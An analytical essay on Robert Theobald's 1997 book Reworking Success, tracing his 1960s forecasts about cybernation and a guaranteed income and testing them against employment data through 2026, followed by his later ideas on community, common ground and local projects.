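# Robert Theobald's Reworking Success (1997): Work, Growth and Community After the Industrial Era

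## Theobald's argument of the 1960s and the book of 1997

Robert Theobald's *Reworking Success* (1997), subtitled *New Communities at the Millennium*, is a short book about the goals by which a rich country judges itself. Theobald argued that economic growth and a paid job for everyone could no longer serve as these goals, and that local communities would have to play a large part in working out new ones. He wrote the text for the Massey Lectures, a yearly series on Canadian radio, and published it as a book when the lectures fell through. He had by then spent more than thirty years asking how people are to live when production requires few workers.

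Theobald was born in India in 1929, the son of a British businessman. He studied economics at Cambridge and later at Harvard, according to his November 1999 obituary in The Seattle Times, *Robert Theobald, 70, Futurist And Author*. He worked independently of any university, writing books, making broadcasts and lecturing to governments and businesses. In the 1960s he described himself as a consulting economist, but newspapers later tended to call him a "futurist".

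### Abundance and the missing income

According to The Nation's *This Week in ‘Nation’ History*, the New York weekly devoted its entire issue of 11 May 1963 to nine chapters by Theobald. Later that year he published them as a book, *Free Men and Free Markets*. Theobald thought American farms and factories could now produce more than the country's people had the money to buy, the reverse of the scarcity that economists had long described as their subject.

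Theobald's reasoning starts from a distinction between automation and what he called cybernation, which he drew in *Cybernation and Human Rights* (Theobald, 1964), an essay for the magazine Liberation. An automated line takes in a block of metal at one end and delivers a finished engine block at the other. It is fast but inflexible, which limits how many people it can replace. Cybernation uses a computer to control the machinery and make decisions, so the system becomes flexible and a few people can run what used to need a workforce. Theobald expected such systems to take over all repetitive work, mental as well as physical, "in the relatively near future". He cited unnamed authorities who thought that conventional work might eventually need only 10% of the labour force, or even 2%.

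So output can rise while the need for labour falls. But most households get their income from a job. If the jobs disappear, the people who held them cannot buy what the machines make, and the gains go to those who are already rich. Theobald imagined a twenty-first-century historian baffled by a country where "those with many unsatisfied needs had no money" and those with money needed little more.

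Theobald wrote in 1963 that unemployment would rise among the unskilled, older workers, the young and minorities, and that "no conceivable rate of economic growth" would prevent it. In his 1964 essay, he estimated that for eight years the country had been able to produce some $60 billion more in goods and services than it did, and that its capacity was growing by at least $30 billion a year. He expected this annual increase to reach $60 billion before the end of the 1970s and $150 billion by the end of the century. Spending would have to rise by the same amount each year just to keep the unused capacity from growing.

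Theobald used government figures for unemployment but argued that they were too low. The official rate had stayed around 5.5% or higher in the early sixties. In 1963 it reached 17% among teenagers and 27% among black teenagers. He added people who had stopped looking for work and those stranded in declining farming and mining districts, and estimated that about eight million people wanted jobs, against 3.6 million in the statistics. In the months before the essay appeared, the official rate had fallen to 5.1%. Theobald attributed this mainly to people giving up the search for work, which meant they were no longer counted as unemployed. A shrinking share of people in the labour force supported this explanation. Still, it allowed him to treat both a rise and a fall in unemployment as evidence for his argument, so it is hard to see what figure would have counted against it.

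Critics first attacked Theobald's use of the word "abundance". *New Radicalism*, a 1965 essay in *Partisan Review*, accused him of an elementary confusion. When economists call resources scarce, they mean that labour and materials have more than one possible use, so that even a rich society has to choose among them, not that people go hungry. The essay attributed the farm surpluses that Theobald offered as proof of abundance to politics, since every state has two senators whatever its population and the farm states used their votes. The criticism is right about the term but does less damage to Theobald's practical complaint, because idle factories next to people who cannot afford their products are a problem even if "abundance" is the wrong word.

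A critic in Modern Age, a conservative journal, raised a deeper objection. Output per worker in private industry had roughly doubled in twenty-five years without causing mass unemployment. Workers had taken about 60% of the gain in higher pay and 40% in shorter hours, and employment had moved towards education, medicine, travel and entertainment. Theobald's case rests on his claim that computers broke with this pattern rather than merely continuing the technological change of the previous century and a half. Unemployment on the scale he forecast did not arrive in the decades that followed.

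### Why retraining would not do

Theobald agreed that workers' skills did not match the available jobs, but he did not think training would solve the problem. *The Negative Income Tax and Other Welfare Proposals* (Peel, 1967), a report written for the Library of Congress, describes Theobald's view that the country had an "unemployability" problem: jobs were vacant while some people could not find an employer who would hire them at a socially acceptable wage. He thought workers now needed at least a high-school diploma to compete with machines, but the Department of Labor expected as many as 30% of students to leave school without one. Machines were also gaining skills every year, so workers who retrained might still be behind the newest machines.

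Theobald objected that unemployment insurance and Social Security left the tie between jobs and income intact. They paid modest sums to particular groups, whereas he thought poverty should be the only test. The rules could also trap people. An older worker who called himself retired could not take a job without affecting his Social Security. A younger worker had to change his circumstances so thoroughly to qualify for relief that he then found it hard to get off.

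### Basic Economic Security

Theobald proposed paying people an income whether or not they had a job, a scheme he called Basic Economic Security. Peel describes how it would work. Every citizen would qualify, as would anyone who had lived in the United States for five consecutive years. Theobald first set the guarantee at $1,000 a year for each adult and $600 for each child. He later raised these amounts to $1,050 and $650 and wanted them to rise by at least 5% a year to keep pace with prices and productivity. He regarded even the higher amounts as bare subsistence. The government would pay weekly, probably through the income tax system, and recalculate each household's entitlement once a year.

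The payment was a top-up. The government would make good the whole difference between a household's private income and its guarantee, and then add a premium of 10% of whatever the household had earned or received from its assets. Take a couple with two children, whose guarantee at the later rates came to $3,400:

- With no other income, they received $3,400.
- With $2,000 of private income, they received $1,400 to reach the guarantee and a premium of $200, which brought their total to $3,600.

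Two thousand dollars of earnings thus left the family only $200 better off, a 90% tax. Other plans of the time took a much smaller share of earnings but guaranteed much less to people who had none. The free-market economist Milton Friedman illustrated his negative income tax (a payment from the tax office to people whose income falls below a set line) with an example that guaranteed a family of four $1,500 and let it keep half of what it earned. James Tobin's version would have guaranteed the same family $1,600 and let it keep two-thirds. Peel attributes the difference to Theobald's premise that a strong incentive to work has little value where jobs are scarce. The design therefore depended on his forecast of scarce jobs, because a 90% tax would have discouraged many people from working if jobs had stayed plentiful. Theobald himself came to think that some of the rival plans rewarded earnings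 less clumsily.

Theobald cared more about the legal form of the guaranteed income than about the sums. He wanted it to be an absolute constitutional right that no agency or court could suspend or limit, because a government that could cut off people's livelihoods might become tyrannical. He expected it gradually to replace Social Security, unemployment compensation, public assistance, food stamps and housing subsidies. Friedman also hoped to abolish most of these programmes, but his aim was a freer market, while Theobald wanted "to move forward into a new societal order".

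Theobald's 1964 essay gives a clearer idea of what that order might contain. In it he called the end of toil "the lifting of the curse of Adam". He proposed paying students a salary, perhaps from age 14, because he thought someone learning was working at least as usefully as someone in a factory. He wanted manufacturers to be financially responsible for shoddy goods, partly because humanity's survival required "maximum economy in the use of raw materials". He also blamed a series of violent incidents, and the conduct of the bystanders who watched them, on a society that set people only economic challenges. These ideas were asides in an essay about income, but thirty years later they were central to his thinking.

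### The memorandum to President Johnson

On 22 March 1964 a group of academics, activists and writers calling themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on three upheavals: cybernation, nuclear weapons and the worldwide demand for human rights. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal (who noted that he disagreed with parts of it) and Michael Harrington, whose book *The Other America* described American poverty. Most of the memorandum was about cybernation.

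The committee extended the argument about income by explaining how unemployment spreads. People without jobs become "minimum consumers", able to buy little beyond necessities. Firms therefore do not produce the other things these people would have bought, so more workers lose their jobs and cut their spending. Military and space programmes, about a tenth of national output, were hiding how far this had gone. The committee cited growth in output per hour of work of more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963 as evidence that computers had begun to change production, but three years is a short period from which to conclude that a new era had begun.

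The committee asked above all for "an unqualified commitment to provide every individual and every family with an adequate income". This unconditional right would replace the existing patchwork of welfare measures. The committee also listed nine steps for the years of transition. The government should train an extra 100,000 teachers a year, spend at least $2 billion a year on public works and support the building of 700,000 to a million low-cost homes a year. It should also invest in public transport and public power, find civilian uses for old military bases, redistribute income through the tax system and use its licensing powers to regulate the speed of cybernation. Trade unions should organise the unemployed. Planning bodies at local, regional and federal level would coordinate these measures.

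Theobald played a large part in the memorandum. *The Triple Revolution*, a notice in Dissent, two of whose editors had signed the memorandum, names three people who prepared it: W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science publisher Gerard Piel, and Theobald. Whole passages on hidden unemployment recur almost word for word in Theobald's Liberation essay that August. Because the essay came later, the overlap alone doesn't show who wrote them. But Theobald had already made the memorandum's central proposal, a guaranteed income to replace the broken link between income and jobs, in The Nation ten months before the memorandum.

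He did not accept the rest. In a footnote, he and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker and author, objected to the list of transitional measures. They held that machines would fill any new openings for conventional work, and that people should turn to new kinds of "work" and "leisure". They therefore thought dams and housing programmes suited the old economy of scarcity better than the passage to abundance. This was the consistent position on their premises, because a committee that believed jobs were vanishing for good had no obvious reason to count, as this one did, how many jobs each billion dollars of public works would create.

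Lee White, an assistant special counsel at the White House, replied on 6 April. He thanked Ferry and pointed to the War on Poverty and to a planned commission on technological change. The committee had already told the President that such measures seemed bound to fall short. The commission reported in February 1966. It recommended guaranteed incomes for all, according to FEE, a free-market foundation hostile to the idea.

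### The book of 1997

New Society Publishers of Gabriola Island, British Columbia, published *Reworking Success* as a 120-page paperback. Westhues (1997), in *Review of Robert Theobald, Reworking Success*, written for the Catholic New Times that June, describes its three parts. The first is an economic history in which Theobald compares 1945 to 1973, when he saw the citizen as a "euphoric consumer", with 1974 to 1996, when people were "making do". He concludes that growth can no longer measure success. The second part sets out principles for people who want to change things, chiefly the search for common ground between opponents. The third looks ahead with guarded hope, drawing on "emerging successes", projects that Theobald believed worked because local people had taken decisions away from central bureaucracies.

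The publisher's description puts the central claim starkly: to survive, societies must overhaul their whole idea of success. Maximum growth, globalisation and international competitiveness are the aims to give up. Three criteria replace them:

- **Ecological integrity:** a society succeeds if it respects nature and keeps the living world in working order.
- **Participatory decision-making:** citizens take an effective part in decisions.
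- **Social cohesion:** people hold together, on the basis of an idea of justice very different from the present one.

None of these is an amount of money, and a guaranteed income alone would not deliver any of them. In 1963 Theobald's remedy was a set sum for each adult and each child, which only a national government could enact. By 1997 he was asking communities to decide what they wanted, and he had grown wary of fixed lists. *Requirements for Success*, his undated essay on the "new era", warns that there is no one right way to say what leads to success and calls its own list neither final nor complete.

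Reworking Success repeats Theobald's old warning about machines. In a passage quoted by The Seattle Times, he predicts that, without a rapid change of direction, technology "will deprive many people of the possibility of earning a living". He adds that rampant technology "will leach the meaning out of life", a fear absent from his earlier talk of Adam's curse.

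## The evidence from economic history and the forecast about computers

Theobald's economic history in *Reworking Success*, which Westhues called "lucid", places the turning point at 1973, and official American figures do show a break around that year. The figures for output per hour and family income begin in 1947 and those for unemployment in 1948, so they miss only the start of his pre-1973 period.

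| United States | Late 1940s to 1973 | After 1973, to 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output per hour | about 2.8% | about 1.5% |
| Median family income, after inflation | roughly doubled | rose by about a tenth |
| Average unemployment rate | 4.8% | 6.8% |

All three measures worsened, which supports Theobald's description of the two periods. But the figures for output per hour don't fit his explanation well. If computers had been replacing workers in factories and offices, the remaining hours of work should have become much more productive. Instead, productivity grew at about half its earlier pace, so technology was saving less labour in the years of making do than in the years of euphoric consumption.

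People in the 1960s had some reason to expect the opposite. Harrington (1965), in *Statues of Daedalus*, pointed out that American output per hour had risen by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947, by 3.1% from 1958 to 1963 and by 3.6% from 1960 to 1963. Output per hour doubles in 35 years at 2%, and in about 20 at 3.6%. But the period of fastest growth included the recovery from a recession. Firms often keep more staff than they need in a slump, so output per hour jumps when orders return.

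One argument against Theobald became weaker after 1973. Rousseas (1965), the economist who attacked his use of "abundance" in *New Radicalism*, observed that real wages had risen roughly in line with productivity for 65 years. Workers' share of national output had also stayed very steady. New machinery had therefore made workers richer, and Rousseas expected this to continue. From 1973 to 1996, however, output per hour rose by about 40% and the median family's income by only a tenth. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the two series use different price indexes and family income leaves out employers' growing spending on health insurance. But a gap remains after correcting for these differences, and it fits Theobald's fear that the gains would go to people already well off.

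Theobald's own explanation was that rich economies have trouble selling what they can make. In *The Healing Century*, six radio talks from about 1998, he held that this had been the core economic problem for more than 150 years. In the nineteenth century, the colonial powers shipped their surplus to their dependencies and accepted debt in return. In the early twentieth century, industrial countries paid workers a living wage so that they could buy the goods. Later in the century, households borrowed, while new middle classes in poorer countries and heavy investment in Asia added to demand. Theobald saw the Asian financial crisis as a sign that these methods were ceasing to work. He pointed to overcapacity in cars and computers and warned that prices might fall.

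This is a reasonable account of how a slump reinforces itself, but it fits the 1970s badly. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1973 and 1981, whereas a general shortage of buyers would have pushed them down. The general fall in American prices that Theobald thought possible did not happen either.

### Goods or time

In an interview for The Spokesman-Review's *The Pitfalls Of Success*, Theobald complained that people had taken the gains from technology "in 'stuff' rather than in time". The following illustrative example, which is not from the book, uses numbers to make the complaint easier to judge.

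Suppose someone works 40 hours a week and produces 40 baskets of goods. Output per hour grows by 2% a year, so after 35 years it has doubled, since 1.02 multiplied by itself 35 times is almost exactly 2. The worker can now produce:

- 80 baskets in 40 hours,
- 40 baskets in 20 hours, or
- 60 baskets in 30 hours.

If output per hour doubles and a country's people want no more goods than before, either everyone can work half the hours, or half the workers can keep a 40-hour week while the other half have no job. In the 1960s Theobald feared the second outcome. By the 1990s he was complaining that people had mostly chosen more goods instead, which keeps everyone employed as long as they keep buying.

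The same calculation applies to the years Theobald called making do. Output per hour rose 40% between 1973 and 1996, enough to cut a 40-hour week to about 28 hours with no loss of output. But the official average for production and non-supervisory workers in private firms fell only from about 38.5 hours in 1964 to 34.5 in 1997, partly because part-time jobs spread. Theobald said in his radio talk that full-time workers were putting in longer hours than before. The critic in Modern Age had found that workers took about 40% of an earlier generation's gains as free time, so they had not always favored "stuff" over free time so strongly.

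The arithmetic does not show that people chose their hours, let alone that they chose badly. Few employees can offer to work 28 hours for 28 hours' pay, because employers set the hours, and some costs, such as health insurance, are the same for part-time and full-time workers. The median family also received little of the extra output. If it had cut its hours by more than a quarter, its income would have fallen below the 1973 level. Theobald's complaint applies best to households that shared in the gains.

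### Three separate complaints about growth

Theobald argued that economic growth damages the ecosystems it depends on, that it no longer supplies enough good jobs, and that more consumption no longer makes people happier. Each claim could be true even if the others were false, so evidence for one does not establish the others. For example, people in a country with clean air and full employment could still be unhappy.

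The book seems to treat the ecological claim mostly as a premise. Elizabeth Renzetti, who reviewed it for the trade magazine Quill and Quire, wrote that Theobald "makes a leap at the outset" when he declares that growth and consumption cannot continue at their current pace. He explained more of his reasoning in the radio talk. The world's population had grown from 1.6 billion to 5.85 billion within the century. "Certain studies", which he did not name, had found that people were already using about half of all natural growth. Theobald reasoned that a further doubling would leave nothing for other species.

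That conclusion rests on an unstated assumption that the use of natural growth rises as fast as the economy. Suppose the figure of one half is right and the economy grows by 2% a year. If each unit of output keeps using the same amount of natural growth, people will use all of it in 35 years. If the amount used per unit falls by 1% a year, this will take about 70 years, and if it falls by 2% a year, total use will stay about the same. The studies he cited therefore point to a limit on the use of living things, which limits economic growth only if the two keep rising together. Theobald partly accepted this when he said that people might find substitutes for scarce resources. He thought wastes were the harder problem, and that nobody could find more land, water or air. Since nobody knew where the limits lay, he wanted population, production and waste held down as soon as possible. This argument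 for caution is stronger than the one based on doubling because it doesn't depend on a precise figure, but it still gives no reason to restrain parts of the economy that use few materials, such as teaching or nursing.

Theobald supported the claim about jobs with the comparison of the two periods, which is the best evidence of the three. He added in the talk that unemployment in most rich countries stood at levels "unthinkable as little as ten years ago", and he called the United States "the apparent exception". His statement was too strong for Canada, whose public was the book's first intended audience. Canadian unemployment was above 9% in 1997, but it had been about 12% in 1983.

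Rousseas wrote in *New Radicalism* that there is no necessary connection between how fast an economy grows and how many people it employs. A government that wanted to could keep everyone in work with no growth at all, and a fast-growing economy could leave many people idle. If Rousseas was right, Theobald could give up growth as a goal without giving up full employment, but Theobald wanted to drop both. High unemployment after 1973 does not show that full employment had become impossible, because governments may have stopped pursuing it or put lower inflation first.

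The claim about happiness has the weakest support. Theobald said that most people in developed countries had reached the point where more "stuff" does not add to their satisfaction. His evidence was that shoppers had held back over recent Christmases, but this could equally have meant that they were short of money. Testing the claim would require asking people about their lives over many years and comparing their answers with their incomes. Economists have disputed the results of such surveys since the 1970s. Theobald plainly did not mean the claim to apply to poor people, since he had spent years pointing out that there were many of them.

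Theobald thought that if contented consumers stopped buying, an economy organised like the present one would suffer unemployment and eventually a depression. People would therefore have to keep consuming things that did not please them, damaging the natural world, to keep one another in work. This is why he wanted new ways of organising work as well as new measures of success, since a change in people's tastes alone would put many of them out of work.

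### From abundance to limits

In 1964 Theobald wrote that machines could turn out "effectively unlimited quantities of both goods and services". He supported this claim by citing U Thant, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, who had said that resources no longer limited what developed countries could decide to do. In the same essay Theobald briefly mentioned saving raw materials, but this did not affect his main argument.

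*Reworking Success* (1997) restated a position against material growth as the main goal that Theobald had turned to a quarter of a century earlier. In *Robert Theobald*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, a friend remembered his 1970 book *An Alternative Future for America* as a warning that the country faced a police state, "environmental meltdown" and economic disparity unless it stopped making exponential growth in material things its main goal. In *Requirements for Success*, published in the periodical Thinkpeace in August 1994, Theobald asked people to honour ecological limits, including "unknowable, critical thresholds".

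Abundance is compatible with ecological limits if it means that a society can produce enough with little labour. A machine can raise output per hour without changing output per tonne of material. A country that took its productivity gains as free time could therefore have abundance within those limits, because the 20-hour week in the illustration needs no more steel or timber than the 40-hour week it replaced. But unlimited quantities of goods are incompatible with ecological limits, and Theobald had to give up that phrase. Rousseas had already objected to it on economic grounds in *New Radicalism*. He wrote that goods were not infinitely available without regard to cost, and he doubted that technology would make output rise at an ever-increasing rate.

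The change also affects Theobald's best-known proposal, a guaranteed income, which he had justified in 1964 partly by pointing to unused factory capacity. Once he believed that production was straining the natural world, he could no longer treat idle capacity as waste. A guaranteed income can still be defended as a way of sharing limited output, but then somebody has to consume less so that the poor can consume more, which is much harder to ask of voters than spending a surplus.

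Theobald also became more pessimistic about what machines do to people. In 1964 he had noticed that people without jobs lost self-respect. *Reworking Success*, in a passage on technology also quoted by The Spokesman-Review, treated the loss of meaning as a harm separate from lost livelihoods, so an income would not cure it. In the radio talk he said that he was no technophobe. He thought people were hungry for "authentic relationships" with one another and nature, and that an emphasis on what can be measured and owned kept them from seeing this. He also thought that societies look at the first effect of an invention and ignore the later ones, and his example was nuclear power, once advertised as too cheap to meter. None of this is evidence that technology makes life less meaningful, and the loss he had in mind would be difficult to measure.

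### The employment record

In 1963, Theobald forecast that unemployment would rise whatever the rate of growth. The American unemployment rate averaged 5.7% that year. It was 3.5% in 1969, 4.9% in 1997, when *Reworking Success* came out, 4.0% in 2000, and 4.0% again in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

Theobald could have attributed the low unemployment of 1969 to the Vietnam War, which kept millions of men in uniform and arms factories busy. The low unemployment of 2000 is harder to explain this way, because defence spending had by then fallen to about 3% of national output. Unemployment was also high for long stretches, with yearly averages near 10% in 1982 and 2010, but those peaks followed recessions and the rate later came down, whereas Theobald had forecast a lasting rise.

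Another of Theobald's predictions can be tested more strictly, and it was wrong by tens of millions of jobs. He wrote in 1964 that a large proportion of Americans born in the fifties and sixties had "no prospect of ever holding an ordinary job". In 2000 those people were between about 30 and 50 years old, and roughly four in five Americans aged 25 to 54 were in work. The Secretary of Labor, whom he quoted, had counted 69 million jobs at the start of 1964. By October 2026, 163.6 million people had work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

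Artificial intelligence provides a new test of the old forecast, since computers can now do mental work far beyond the repetitive tasks Theobald had in mind. The job figures for 2026 show slow hiring but no mass unemployment. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) put average growth at 71,000 jobs a month over the year. The economist Dean Baker told the agency that with almost no net immigration, even 47,000 a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. Professional and business services, which include much of the office work that AI might replace, had added 269,000 jobs since October 2025, while the information industry lost about 33,000 between August and October. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs in November, with help from heavy investment in AI, as Rainey noted. Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas saw an economy settling into slow job growth, with higher productivity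 making up for more of the weak hiring. That is closer to what Theobald expected, but a shortage of workers would also slow hiring, and falling unemployment suggests such a shortage. National totals could miss a serious effect on beginners or on a single occupation, and they are weak evidence about the years ahead.

Theobald's answer to low unemployment figures in 1964 was that they leave out people who have stopped looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes enough data to repeat his calculation. In October 2026 it counted 7.1 million unemployed and another 6.0 million who wanted a job but did not meet the definition, because they had not looked in the past four weeks or could not start. The total of 13.1 million is about 7% of everyone working or wanting work. Including another 4.8 million who worked part-time but wanted full-time work brings the share to about 10%. Theobald's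 1964 estimate of eight million was about 11% of the labour force. He was right that the official rate understates the number of people who want more work. But his argument required the uncounted share to grow, and after six decades of computers the broader share is no higher than his own estimate. Involuntary part-time work has fallen from nearly 4% of the labour force in 1962 to 2.8%.

Even this count would leave out people who no longer want a job. Rainey reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year, which sounds like the silent withdrawal Theobald described. However, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) put the share of people of prime working age who had a job at 80.7%, unchanged from the month before and only slightly below its level in 2000. Population ageing explains much of the longer-term decline in the share of adults who work or look for work.

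By the time of the radio talks, Theobald had a different answer. He conceded that American unemployment had fallen to levels people thought impossible at the start of the nineties, but said that "more and more jobs are at low income levels and do not provide benefits". The record from 1973 to 1996 offers considerable support for this, since the median family gained so little from a more productive economy. His answer also has some force in 2026. Rainey reported that hourly pay rose by 3.0% over a year in which prices rose by 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought less than before. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, described the labour market as "low hire, low fire", which protects people who have jobs but makes it hard to find a better one. Berger found pay rising at an annual rate of 3.65% over the latest three months, close to the rate of inflation, so the squeeze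 may be easing.

But bad jobs are a different problem from vanishing jobs. If machines had made most workers unnecessary, workers could not become scarce, and paying people whether or not they worked might be the only way to support them. Where employers still need workers, a shortage can raise pay. This happened in the United States in the late 1990s, just as Theobald was urging people to give up the goal of full employment. As unemployment fell towards 4% and the minimum wage rose, low-paid workers had their first sustained rise in real wages for about two decades.

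## The proposals on work, community and learning, and the examples behind them

If full employment stops being a goal, people still need something to do and something to live on. Theobald's proposals on work in *Reworking Success* deal mainly with the need for something to do. In her Quill & Quire review, Elizabeth Renzetti quotes his warning that the future is bleak unless people find ways to "keep everybody positively involved in their geographical, professional, and network communities". This goal includes everybody, as full employment does, but a person's part in a community may or may not be a job.

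### Fewer jobs as an opening

Theobald counted any useful activity as work, whether or not an employer paid for it. Someone who nurses a parent at home does much the same work as a paid carer, but only the paid carer is counted in the employment figures. According to The Spokesman-Review, the idea came to him on a walk home. He realised that people had been manipulated into treating jobs and consumption as the centre of their lives, and he wondered what would happen if a society arranged its economy to fit the life its people wanted.

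Westhues found the book "especially insightful" on the possibilities created when the "big economy" needs less employment. In *Death and Rebirth*, a speech given in Ashland, Oregon, in June 1999, Theobald (1999) proposed quality of life as the core goal of the next century. People would have more time for themselves, their families and their communities, and would care far less about the quantity of goods. He thought they could get more enjoyment from fewer things and do less damage to nature. On this view, people benefit from a fall in the need for labour if they use it to gain free time.

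He also defended doing nothing. In the same speech, he said that daydreaming is essential to creativity and part of a healthy life, and he took the "total intolerance of truancy" in schools as a sign of how much order adults demand. Defending idleness goes further than recognizing the value of unpaid work, because it values free time even when nobody does anything useful with it.

But people with more free time still need an income. In the 1960s Theobald proposed a guaranteed income, but it is uncertain whether he still relied on it in 1997. Neither Westhues nor Renzetti mentions one, and neither does the publisher's description. These texts are short, so the book may well discuss it somewhere, but two reviewers would probably not both have left out a proposal central to the book. In the first of his radio talks, *The Healing Century*, Theobald discusses poverty and unemployment at length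 without proposing a guaranteed income. In Ashland he asked only for "more creative ways to compensate those who lose their livelihoods" when ecological limits force a change.

Compensation of that kind is much narrower than a guaranteed income. It would help a fishing crew whose grounds the government closed to protect the stock, but not a clerk replaced by a computer or someone who had never had a livelihood. Yet Theobald warned in the book that technology would leave many people unable to earn a living. Either he still assumed some general income, or his proposals on work were incomplete.

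### Common ground

In the Ashland speech Theobald said that free markets are the best way to decide *how* to do things, but people have to decide *what* is worth doing. A market can find the cheapest way to build a road, for example, but local residents should decide whether they would rather have a park. According to Renzetti, the book applies this to government by proposing that social policy begin in communities, where diverse groups committed to common goals would plan it.

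Theobald argued in his first radio talk that central institutions were losing power. He said that they depend on leaders' ability to "coerce and dominate", and that people no longer accept leaders deciding how they should live. As evidence he pointed to grassroots opposition to the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, a draft treaty to protect foreign investors, which rich countries abandoned later in 1998. The campaign shows that loosely organised citizens could help defeat a plan that governments favoured. But the campaigners won by opposing the treaty outright, which is not what Theobald was recommending.

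Theobald recommended seeking common ground. Westhues traces the book's use of the term to Joseph Bernardin, the archbishop of Chicago, who in 1996 started an initiative to bring quarrelling American Catholics into conversation. Theobald wrote in the book that a first step was to get past "our tendency to adopt polar positions, which we then treat as non-negotiable".

Theobald gave his reasons elsewhere. In the radio talk he said that people now start from such different premises that they can reason carefully and still reach opposite conclusions, and that more argument does not bring them together. He thought existing ways of making decisions could not cope with these differences and that the conflict might turn violent. In *Requirements for Success*, his 1994 list of promising patterns, he added that extremes "can crowd out the most perceptive voices and workable alternatives". But in Ashland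 he called conflict "inevitable and desirable" because it shows where something has to change.

Suppose, to use an example that is not Theobald's, that logging for a town's sawmill is filling its river with silt. The mill workers insist on keeping every job, and the anglers insist that no more trees be cut. If neither side will move, the town can only vote, and the losers will try to reverse the result at the next election. A common-ground meeting would begin by asking why each side holds its position. The workers want a secure income, and the anglers want clear water. The mill could log away from the banks, or the town could pay some of the workers to restore the river. Neither option was available while the two sides were arguing over their original demands.

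The method works less well when one side has to lose. If the only timber worth cutting stands on the riverbank, the workers and the anglers cannot both have what they want, however well they listen. Theobald himself told his Ashland audience to expect "very few win/win/win solutions", and his call for compensation makes sense only if some people lose. But a town that has just lost its main employer would struggle to pay compensation. The money would have to come from a regional or national government, and Theobald wanted to take power away from those governments. Towns downstream also have an interest in the decision but are not represented at the meeting.

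Citizens in general have less in common than Bernardin's Catholics, who already shared a faith and a church. Theobald sometimes dealt with this by choosing participants who agreed with him. He was helping to plan a conference of about 300 people at the University of Canberra for September 1999, where participants would not argue about whether the current system was viable and could take for granted that the twenty-first century had to be profoundly different. This saves a lot of time, but it leaves out the people with whom common ground is hardest to find. His writing on ecology has a similar difficulty. He wrote in 1994 that people could no longer expect to form complete, objective pictures of reality, yet in the radio talk he called it "unarguable" that growth in population and production would at some point overstrain the natural world.

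### Learning in small groups

Theobald liked to say that when information doubles, "knowledge halves and wisdom quarters". He did not think people mainly lacked information, and in the radio talk he wanted them to learn to make sense of their own circumstances, from the family up to the whole globe, without waiting for a master theory. In his 1994 list he called the aim "collective intelligence", meaning a group's ability to see, think and act together. He thought this depended on how well its members used their differences.

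In *June 1998 communique*, a letter to his e-mail network, Theobald (1998) wrote that the keys to this kind of learning were a willingness to listen to people one disagrees with and very small groups, so that everybody can speak. He also had a theory of how the learning would change society. He cited "hard evidence", which he did not identify, that about 25% of people in rich countries believed in fundamental change, and said that most of them felt alone. If they discovered how many others agreed with them, he expected change to come very quickly.

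Australia Connects, a project planned for October 1999, shows how this was supposed to work:

1. On a Thursday evening, citizens would meet in town halls and talk in small groups with the people who currently made decisions.
2. From Friday to Sunday, groups would meet in workplaces, schools, churches, homes and pubs, and each would settle on what mattered most to it.
3. On the Sunday, everyone would gather in parks and see how many others had taken part.

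The plan would make people visible to one another, as Theobald's theory required. But a group that had decided what mattered most to it would have no power to act on its choice, and Theobald did not say in his speech which council or parliament would have to respond. The 25% figure also supports the plan less than he supposed. Even if it was right, three-quarters of the population did not share the belief, and those who did could have wanted very different changes.

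Theobald used the same approach when he wrote. Renzetti notes that he drew ideas for the book from his internet discussion groups, at a time when most households had no connection. He had earlier coordinated Action Linkage, a national network of activists, according to a note in a magazine issue he guest-edited. His friend Stephen Silha recalled in The Christian Science Monitor that Theobald first issued most of his books as "pre-publication copies", with space for readers to challenge him and add their own ideas. Discussion groups can catch mistakes and supply examples, but people who join a writer's list tend to share the writer's outlook.

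Theobald said less about schools. Someone who heard him speak in Vancouver remembered a message about the state of the education system, but his later talks contain no plan for changing it.

### Local projects and what became of them

Theobald thought most of the necessary inventions already existed. He urged his Ashland audience to put less effort into creating new ones and more into finding and sharing those that worked. The book includes "emerging successes" so that a reader in one town can see what another town has done and adapt it without needing permission from a ministry.

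Westhues compares the book's examples with projects in southwestern Ontario that Jane Buchan described in a 1996 book. They include community gardens, farming without ploughing, a family birthing home in St. Jacobs and experiments in Perth County with restorative justice, in which offenders and victims try to agree on how to repair the harm. Westhues gives no results for these projects. In the Ashland speech, Theobald gives two examples of his own, which had very different outcomes.

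Both concerned Y2K, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Wayne Schumacher of Ashland had designed folding triangular placards to show where people needed help in an emergency. He later wrote that nobody else had thought much of them until Theobald praised them in the speech. That October, Schumacher and others tested them in a retirement community, a mobile home park, two large apartment complexes, a university housing complex and several ordinary neighbourhoods. "They worked great!" he told Theobald in a letter that appears in Virnig's *Opening Words of Robert Theobald's Memorial Celebration* (1999).

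In the second case, the city of Portland had a model ready for teaching people, neighbourhood by neighbourhood, how to prepare for any disaster, but by June 1999 the city council had blocked it. Theobald asked his listeners to write in support of the mayor so that "the political balance in the city would change", and to tell the councillors responsible that their stance was unacceptable. He urged this ordinary political pressure in the same speech in which he called for an end to adversarial thinking. The opposition came from Portland's own elected councillors, so bringing the decision closer to home had not removed it.

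The Ashland test shows that neighbours could use a cheap device across several kinds of housing without help from a national agency. It shows little more, because the inventor judged the result himself, in a kind letter to a dying man, and didn't report how many people took part or how quickly help arrived. Theobald had predicted "major trauma" from Y2K, but the date passed with only minor faults, so the placards were never used in the emergency he expected.

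A collection of successes also leaves out similar projects that failed. If 100 towns try community gardens and five of the gardens flourish, a book could describe all five accurately and still mislead readers about the next town's chances. Success in one place also doesn't explain how a project spreads. In the radio talk, Theobald answered this with an idea from chaos theory, that small shifts in a system far out of balance can sometimes produce massive changes. That is true of some systems, but a small shift can just as easily set off a change for the worse, and nobody can tell in advance which shifts will matter.

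### A trial of income without a job

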